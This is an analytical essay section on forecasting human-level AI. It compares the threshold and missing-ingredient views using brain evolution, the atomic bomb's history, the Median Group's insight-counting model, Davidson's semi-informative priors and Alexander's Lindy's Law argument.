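Yudkowsky's position only loosely matches the view people often credit to him, that intelligence has a simple core. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of interdependent specialised processes, drawing on work by Tooby and Cosmides. In the 2008 debate, he argued for the power of insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. On that view, a mind with many parts could still improve all at once, because one insight might apply to most of them.

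Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", far more powerful than today's methods, remains to be discovered. He cites the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof that such a core exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts with random settings. Without any change in its design, it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with survival on the African savannah.

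Hanson's comparison with software directly challenges this argument. A uniform cortex could fill most of the brain while much of what makes people capable sits in small structures elsewhere. Byrnes replies that the design of the whole brain, not just the cortex, has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the brain's connections one by one, so learning must set most of them. But 100,000 lines of code would take up only about 4 megabytes, so the genome has room for Hanson's many tools as well as a general learning algorithm.

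A reader of Byrnes's post objected that a human brain needs 5 to 15 years of upbringing before it can do much, and that nobody has heard of a brilliant feral child. Byrnes answered with Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without having learned a grammatical language from adults. This is good evidence that children bring a lot of their own ability to language. But what matters most for human-level AI is whether the same algorithm would produce science without centuries of accumulated culture, and the example doesn't show that it would.

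Engineers may also have already found the simple core without understanding it. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, describes the success of transformers and similar systems as evidence of principles "we have not yet articulated". People built useful steam engines before anyone worked out thermodynamics. If deep learning is similar, intelligence may well have a simple core, but human-level AI doesn't depend on anyone understanding it.

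### What humans and chimpanzees show

Both sides also cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated about six or seven million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts.

Hanson told AI Impacts that a human without the benefit of culture isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his reading of the research, the decisive change was that our ancestors could accumulate innovations by copying each other. Copying requires someone to watch closely, map another person's movements onto their own, and control their hands well enough to repeat them. Language also helped, and it required a mouth that could make more distinct sounds. Hanson thinks these were modest improvements to abilities that chimpanzees also have, and that together they passed a threshold beyond which culture made humans much more capable.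 Because he sees no new brain architecture behind this change, he doesn't consider it a precedent for a great discovery in AI.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that one improvement explained the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In the 2008 debate, he described a cascade of improvements, each making others more valuable, that never started among chimpanzees. He developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to get from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He took this as a sign that large gains in ability don't require ever more design work.

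Byrnes thinks the short time since humans and chimpanzees split suggests that evolution didn't have to add much. He takes the comparison as further evidence that one fairly simple design produces all the abilities that people have and chimpanzees lack.

All three accept that modest biological changes had enormous results. They disagree about whether those changes improved the brain's general ability to think or mainly its ability to learn from other people. The comparison can't easily separate the two, because every capable adult has had both a human brain and a human upbringing.

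The argument from small steps is also less reassuring than Hanson suggests, even on his own account. In a comment under the interview, a reader pointed out that steady improvement in the inputs had led to a sudden change in the outcome people care about. A laboratory could likewise improve its systems a little at a time and cross an important threshold without realising it. The argument is therefore reassuring only if people could see the threshold coming.

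Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, while one style of stone hand axe stayed in use for more than a million years. An observer could have measured the skulls and charted the trend, but could not have told from the chart what brain size, or which other change, would allow culture to take off.

### Thresholds and missing ingredients

Output that stays flat for years and then rises almost vertically can result from either a threshold or a missing ingredient. A threshold is a level that many small steps reach together, so output can rise suddenly even though the inputs have grown smoothly. A missing ingredient is a single discovery that other progress needs before it can raise output.

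*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS is Drexler's name for AI as many narrow services) gives an example in which it costs $999 billion to create general intelligence and then $1 billion to adapt it to each new task. If the world spends $100 billion a year, AI automates no tasks for almost ten years and then 100 tasks a year. If each of 100 tasks instead cost $10 billion, with no shared cost, AI would automate ten tasks a year from the start.

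Someone who counts automated tasks would get no warning in the first case. If the money bought steady progress towards general intelligence, $999 billion would be a threshold, and someone who knew that figure could predict the date from the spending alone. If the money paid for a search for one idea, $999 billion would only be an average, and the discovery might come after $50 billion or $3 trillion. The example is deliberately extreme, and the post acknowledges that general intelligence is a matter of degree. Today's systems already do many tasks well or partly, so AI's output has not stayed at zero.

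### Could anyone have dated the bomb?

In 2018, a reader arguing against Hanson used nuclear weapons as an example of a threshold. The bomb also depended on a missing ingredient, and forecasters' accuracy differed greatly before and after its discovery.

Before December 1938, nobody knew that uranium atoms could split when neutrons struck them. Physicists had known for decades that atoms held a huge store of energy, but in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called talk of using it "moonshine". Progress in explosives or metalworking wouldn't have helped anyone predict when an atomic bomb would be built, because it had no bearing on whether a chain reaction was possible.

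After the discovery of fission, physicists could work out what a bomb would need. The central quantity was k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Enrico Fermi's first measurement with uranium and graphite, in 1941, implied that k would be only 0.87 even in an infinitely large pile. Purer materials and better arrangements raised it over the next year.

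In late 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago built a nuclear pile layer by layer. With a steady source, the number of neutrons inside a pile is proportional to 1/(1 − k), where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The number is 10 times the source at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99. The team measured the neutrons as they added layers and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical size. The pile produced almost no power until it was complete, but the plot showed in advance roughly how many layers it would need. It went critical on 2 December, the day after they finished the 57th layer.

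Forecasts of the bomb itself were less exact, but they improved as work on its parts progressed. In July 1941, a British government committee code-named MAUD estimated that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, about two and a half years later, but it took four years. In August 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August.

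Even then, the list of parts was incomplete. In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium would start a chain reaction too early in the simple gun design they had planned. They had to develop implosion instead, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and tested it in July 1945. Groves had expected implosion weapons between March and June of that year.

Only people inside the Manhattan Project could use progress on the bomb's parts to predict fairly well when it would be ready. German nuclear physicists held by the British at Farm Hall at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. They understood fission, but they didn't know how far the American work had come, and some had badly misjudged how much uranium a bomb needed.

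AI forecasters have one advantage over those physicists, since they can test many of the systems themselves. But they have no equivalent of k. Fermi knew that 1 was the critical value before he built the pile. Nobody has a theory of what benchmark score or task length corresponds to human-level AI.

### What each would mean for the date

As with METR's time horizons, exponential growth makes the exact height of a threshold matter less. Suppose AI's inputs double every year, and the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten doublings. The chance of crossing it in the first year is 10%. If it hasn't been crossed yet, the chance rises to 11% in the second year and 50% by the ninth, because each doubling that passes rules out one possibility.

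If human-level AI depends on a missing ingredient, progress on everything else mainly determines how soon it could follow the ingredient's discovery. Suppose the ingredient has a constant chance of discovery each year, with an average wait of 30 years, and everything else will be ready in ten years. Human-level AI can't arrive before then. There is a 28% chance that someone will have found the ingredient by that point, in which case human-level AI arrives immediately. If not, the chance is about 3.3% a year until someone finds it. Doubling the speed of all the other work would move the earliest possible date forward by five years but wouldn't make the discovery come any sooner.

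By the same reasoning, if the obstacle to human-level AI is a threshold, a long run of good results shows forecasters how much of the distance AI has covered. If the obstacle is a missing ingredient, the results instead show that the chips, data and engineering will be ready when someone finds it.

Researchers also disagree about how much warning the discovery would give. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly continuous progress, argues that a new approach is usually worse than the old one at first, and that investors and rivals notice it while it is still improving and can see it catching up. The early oil-cracking plants fit this pattern. Byrnes expects much less warning, because he thinks very little research separates a system that seems irrelevant from one far beyond human ability. Language models became useful early by imitating what people write. A system that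 had to work things out for itself might have no commercial value at the level of a chimpanzee, and so attract little attention until it was nearly as capable as a person.

If Byrnes is right, neither benchmark scores nor investment in the new approach would give much warning of human-level AI. But his claim describes a method that nobody has built, while Christiano's has many precedents in technology, so outsiders should start closer to Christiano's view. They should still allow that learning algorithms may behave differently from earlier technologies such as oil refining.

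### What would change their minds

Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of architectures that improved performance 10- or 100-fold could change his mind. He also wanted experiments that varied architecture and effort separately to measure how much each contributed. When he worked in AI, he had noticed that papers gave great credit to a system's architecture, even though most good systems were good because people had put in a lot of work.

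Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs in a study close to the one he described. Their estimates for the largest models, measured in compute, exceed his 100-fold standard. That should count against his view, but the two designs had not received equal effort.

He would also change his view if biologists found a major architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates. He suggested looking at abstraction. All brains seem to arrange information from the concrete to the abstract, but people can talk about abstractions in a way other animals can't, and he allowed that some extra machinery might explain this. He also suggested tracking job automation. American surveys have rated how automated about 800 types of job are, and he said that 25 mostly mundane features of a job predict half the variation in those ratings. As of 2019, that pattern had hardly changed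 in 20 years, so a break in it would suggest that AI was starting to matter. The break would probably come too late to warn that a missing ingredient had been found, since a discovery has to reach workplaces before it affects the ratings.

The simple-core view makes testable claims too. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes argues that large language models will plateau. If they instead reached human level through more compute and many modest improvements, the cortex might still contain a better algorithm, but human-level AI would not have needed it. Every year of steady gains on difficult, open-ended work makes that outcome more likely. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that others also doubt that scale is enough. But a predicted plateau is hard to test without a level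 or a date, because supporters can always place it a little beyond the latest model.

Neuroscience may provide a more independent test. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that nobody knows how the cortex works, and that the simulations built on existing theories are toys. In the preprint *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) tries to explain both the cortex's learning algorithm and the circuits that carry it out, though a theory on paper cannot prove the title's claim. By Byrnes's standard, researchers could turn a complete theory into a simulation that does everything the human cortex does. If they built O'Reilly's algorithm and it scaled no better than a transformer, they would have good reason to doubt either the theory or the idea that the cortex holds the missing ingredient.

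## If breakthroughs are needed, how soon they might come

People who think human-level AI needs new discoveries can still forecast when it will arrive, but they have to estimate how many discoveries are missing and how often researchers make one. The Median Group tried this in 2018 by counting past insights, and Davidson in 2021 by treating AI research as a long series of attempts, each with a small chance of success.

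### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small organisation that studied risks of global catastrophe, listed the major technical insights in the history of AI, meaning fundamental advances in understanding that let a system do more without using more resources. According to a review of forecasting models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, the group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945. The line fitted reasonably well, so insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate for more than seventy years.

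If that rate continues, the arrival date depends only on the share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. If they had found 80% by 2018, after 73 years of steady progress, the other 20% would take 18 more years, until 2036. If they had found half, the rest would take until 2091, and if only a tenth, until 2675.

Nobody knows the share. The Median Group let users enter their own guess or start from a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that the field needs vastly more insights than it has. In a simplified version of the model, the chance that human-level AI arrives within t years is

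1 − (T/(T + t))^α

where T is the 73 years of progress up to 2018 and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent gives more probability to a very long list of missing insights. The table compares this formula with the probabilities in Epoch's review, some of which Epoch interpolated.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group, as given by Epoch AI | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Simplified formula, exponent 0.22 | 3% | 8% | 15% |
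| Simplified formula, exponent 0.5 | 7% | 17% | 31% |
| Simplified formula, exponent 1 | 14% | 30% | 53% |

An exponent of 0.22 comes close to the published figures. It implies a 60% chance that by 2018 researchers had found less than a tenth of the insights they needed, which helps explain why Epoch puts the model's median date after the year 3000. With an exponent of 1, the same history of insights gives a median before 2100. The long wait therefore comes from an assumption about how many insights are left, not from how fast they have arrived.

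The rate may also not be constant. Epoch notes that insights could come more slowly if researchers have already found the easiest ones, or faster if growing investment speeds up discovery. The number of AI researchers grew enormously after 1945, so a constant rate means that each insight took more and more people, as Bloom and his co-authors found in other industries.

The Median Group assumed that AI needs fundamental insights, but its model works much like Hanson's many small steps, with almost all the uncertainty coming from how far AI still has to go. The Epoch staff who reviewed the model gave it only 3% of their confidence across five forecasting models. They gave half to Ajeya Cotra's model, which had a median of 2052 and estimates how much compute human-level AI might need by comparison with the human brain and evolution.

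### Research as a series of trials

Davidson tried to forecast human-level AI (he calls it AGI) with as little information as possible, without listing insights or estimating how far the field had come. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, his basic model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every failed year is evidence that this chance is low.

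The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After N failures and no successes, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(N + 2). With 65 failed years between 1956 and 2021, the chance for 2022 would be 1 in 67, or 1.5%. But the same rule would have told the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 that they had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Transformative technologies almost never arrive that quickly, so Davidson replaced Laplace's starting assumption with one that the forecaster chooses:

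chance on the next trial = v/(v/p + n)

Here p is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first attempt succeeds, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. If p is 1 in 100 and v is 1, the value Davidson mostly used, a hundred failures cut the chance to 1 in 200. If v is 10, they cut it only to 1 in 110.

When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials simplifies to k/(1/p + n + k − 1). Take a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and count the years from 1957 to 2020 as 64 failures. The chance for 2021 is then 1 in 364. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, it is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. This matches Davidson's central estimate for yearly trials, which was 4%. (Epoch's guide gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself, but that would make the chance by 2036 about 15%.)

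The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. Davidson chose it by looking at how long it had taken to achieve comparable things, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that had transformed work and society, and proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. The start date mattered much less. Starting the count in antiquity would add thousands of failed years, but few people were alive then to try, and the results hardly changed once Davidson gave those years less weight.

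Besides defining a trial as a year, Davidson defined it as a 1% rise in the total number of years that people had spent on AI research, and as a 1% rise in the compute used in the largest AI system.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 25% |

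Davidson gave the three definitions equal weight, and his overall central estimate was 8% by 2036. Epoch's summary of his final distribution gives about 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. The central estimate nearly quadruples between the first row and the last because research and compute were both growing quickly and Davidson expected them to keep growing. If success depends on the amount of work done, it is more likely in a year when the field does more work.

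That growth has continued since 2021. The largest training runs went from about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 10^25 in 2024, a hundredfold increase. Those four years contained four trials if each year counts as one, and about 460 if each 1% increase in compute does. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues use, a single year contains 144 trials. If compute had only doubled every two years, a year would contain 35. A thousand trials require a 21,000-fold increase in compute, which would take about seven years at the faster rate and 29 at the slower one.

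Under the compute definition, much of the chance of success therefore falls in the years of fast growth. If spending on chips levels off around 2030, new trials will become rarer and the yearly chance will drop, even if nobody has learned anything discouraging about AI. Under the calendar definition, growth makes no difference, and GPT-4, reasoning models and everything since count only as failures to build human-level AI. With six more failed years, the chance of human-level AI between 2027 and 2036 falls to 2.6%, which is 10/(300 + 70 + 9).

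Davidson acknowledged this weakness. In 2021, he thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high because it didn't account for the fact that the AI systems of the time were clearly far from human level. For the same reason, a forecaster who thinks today's systems are close to human level should expect the model's probabilities to be too low.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch's guide rejected the whole framework, arguing that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to assign one a probability and base all the others on it. This is a fair objection to treating 8% as a measurement. But Davidson's result is still useful against the claim that decades of failure make success by 2036 practically impossible. Under the formula with yearly trials, even a forecaster who ignores every sign of progress since 1956 would need a first-trial probability under about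 1 in 1,500 to get below 1%.

### Who expects a new paradigm

A paradigm here is a general approach to building AI, such as deep learning or large language models. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models need something more. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a 2022 reply to Scott Alexander, he answered "Probably so." Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also doubts that language models can reach human level. In September 2026, the magazine Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still come from deep learning, whereas Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Marcus therefore wants to change an approach older than the 2017 language-model design that LeCun wants to replace.

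*A Bear Case*, written in early 2025 after the release of GPT-4.5, predicts that progress will continue but that "none of the currently known avenues of capability advancement" will be enough for AGI. It gives a rough guess of 5 to 15 years while admitting that the timing is uncertain. Even this forecast, which is sceptical of current methods, therefore suggests that AGI could arrive in the 2030s.

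One participant in the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* gives a reason for such doubts. The participant argues that children work out the concept of a chair largely for themselves and then learn the word for it, and that language models and image generators don't form ideas this way. If human-level AI requires that ability, longer task horizons may not be evidence of progress towards it.

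The other participant admits to being swayed by whoever they spoke to last. Their median date for superintelligence is decades away after they talk to people who think important ideas are missing, but moves closer after they talk to Kokotajlo. This suggests that there is little evidence to decide the point, since a single conversation can move the date by more than most of the corrections to METR's trend would.

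Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project extend measured trends without allowing extra time for any missing discovery. His median for the Automated Coder, mid-2028, is one of the earlier dates, though *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts made that year, also describes a significant cluster of people who expect AI to have very large effects by 2030.

People who doubted language models have often been wrong about particular tasks. LeCun said in 2022 that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. GPT-4 got it right in 2023. That same year, Jessica Taylor said AI might solve a particular word puzzle by 2025, which required a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions, but would probably fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked the prediction false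 and wrote that she had underestimated language models, especially reasoning models.

Her explanation also shows how hard it is to say who was right. If reasoning models are a new paradigm, Taylor could have been right that the language models of 2023 needed a new idea, and wrong only about how soon it would come. If they extend the old paradigm, continued engineering was enough. The two sides could agree on what happened over the past three years and still disagree about whether AI has needed a breakthrough since 2017.

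### Does needing a new paradigm mean a long wait?

Alexander argues in his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if large language models never become AGI, AGI need not be far away. He lists landmarks in the development of today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning through a chain of intermediate steps in 2024.

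Alexander estimates the wait for the next breakthrough with Lindy's Law, the same rule that Gott proposed, under which the median remaining wait equals the time since the last such advance. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine more years. For an advance as big as deep learning, it is sixteen. More generally, if the last such advance was T years ago, the chance of another within t years is t/(T + t). This chance reaches 25% when t is a third of T, which is three years for an advance as big as the transformer and about five for one as big as deep learning. He points out that many people who expect language models to reach AGI without another breakthrough think it will take about that long too.

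That comparison makes the two views look closer than they are, because it sets his 25% date beside other people's main estimates. His medians are 2035 and 2042. Still, 2035 is only a year later than the 2034 median Alexander gave for AGI in *My AI Opinions*, so even on his own figures, needing one more transformer-sized discovery would hardly change the date.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance the missing breakthrough should resemble. The table applies the same rule to five of the landmarks on his list.

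| The next advance will be as big as | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 2027 | 2030 |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 2046 | 2085 |

An estimate based on how often landmarks have arrived, instead of how long ago the last one was, still depends on which advances count. Alexander lists three since 2010. If they continue at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next five years is 61%. If only the transformer was big enough to count, the chance is 27%. If only advances as big as the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning count, there have been two since 1956, and the chance is 13%.

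Alexander also made the list with hindsight, choosing landmarks that led to today's language models. Finding several landmarks in the past few years is easier than knowing which of them will matter in 2050. He leaves out the LSTM, which is the Median Group's minimum standard for an insight, and the methods for training networks that researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s. These omissions leave a 43-year gap in his list, between 1967 and 2010.

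That gap provides a useful test of the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the chance of another landmark by 1985 would have been 50% under Lindy's Law. The next landmark actually came 34 years later, in 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21% chance, so the outcome doesn't refute it, but anyone who had planned around the median would have been badly wrong.

Alexander thinks the next gap will be shorter. Later discoveries may be harder to make, but there are far more AI researchers than there used to be, and AI systems will increasingly help them. He therefore regards Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait. He also thinks a new paradigm could be put to use quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but in his view developers spent most of that time building up to larger models, and today's laboratories already have the computers. The delay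 after 1967 seems to have had a similar cause, since deep learning needed more data and computing power as well as new ideas.

Finally, he argues that a new paradigm may not delay progress at all. As long as language models keep improving with more compute, laboratories have little reason to risk a different approach. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then progress to resume where it left off. On this view, forecasters can extrapolate the trend in language models even if language models never reach human level.

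The best objection is that the next big advance might not be the one that human-level AI needs. Lindy's Law gives an estimate of when researchers will find something as important as the transformer, but that might not be a way for AI to form its own concepts, or whatever else is missing. If each transformer-sized advance has a one in three chance of being the right one, the chance of finding the right one within t years falls from t/(9 + t) to t/(27 + t). The 25% date moves from 2029 to 2035, and the median moves from 2035 to 2053.

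More than one discovery might be missing. The next table assumes that transformer-sized advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the first to arrive are always the ones needed. It uses the same nine years of evidence about the rate.

| Advances still needed | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2029 | 2035 | 53% |
| Two | 2035 | 2048 | 28% |
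| Three | 2041 | 2061 | 15% |

Alexander and the Median Group disagree much less about how often major ideas arrive than about how many are missing. In his essay, Alexander supposes that one more is needed. The Median Group's default distribution puts most of its probability on the field having found less than a tenth of the ideas it needs. The assumption that exactly one breakthrough is missing is already optimistic, and it contributes more to the early date than Lindy's Law does.

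The growing number of researchers may help less than Alexander supposes, for a reason in his own essay. If laboratories won't pursue other paradigms while language models are improving, most of the new researchers aren't looking for one. Lu and colleagues also described researchers crowding into a single approach. The search for alternatives could have grown slowly, or even shrunk, while the field grew very fast. It would presumably speed up if language models stalled, but we could infer little from the years spent on language models about how hard an alternative is to find.

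A quick restart would also require knowing how to train the new system. Replying to Byrnes under *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter pointed out that modern language models have a fairly simple core too. A guide of about 30 pages could explain most of it, yet today's systems took many years of research and development. Developers spent some of those years learning to use compute well. The Chinchilla correction, for example, came five years after the transformer. The commenter also thought developers might be able to combine a new paradigm with language models, which could spare them from starting again. If they can't, a laboratory that found the missing idea in 2030 might have all the chips it needed and still spend several years learning how to train the new system.
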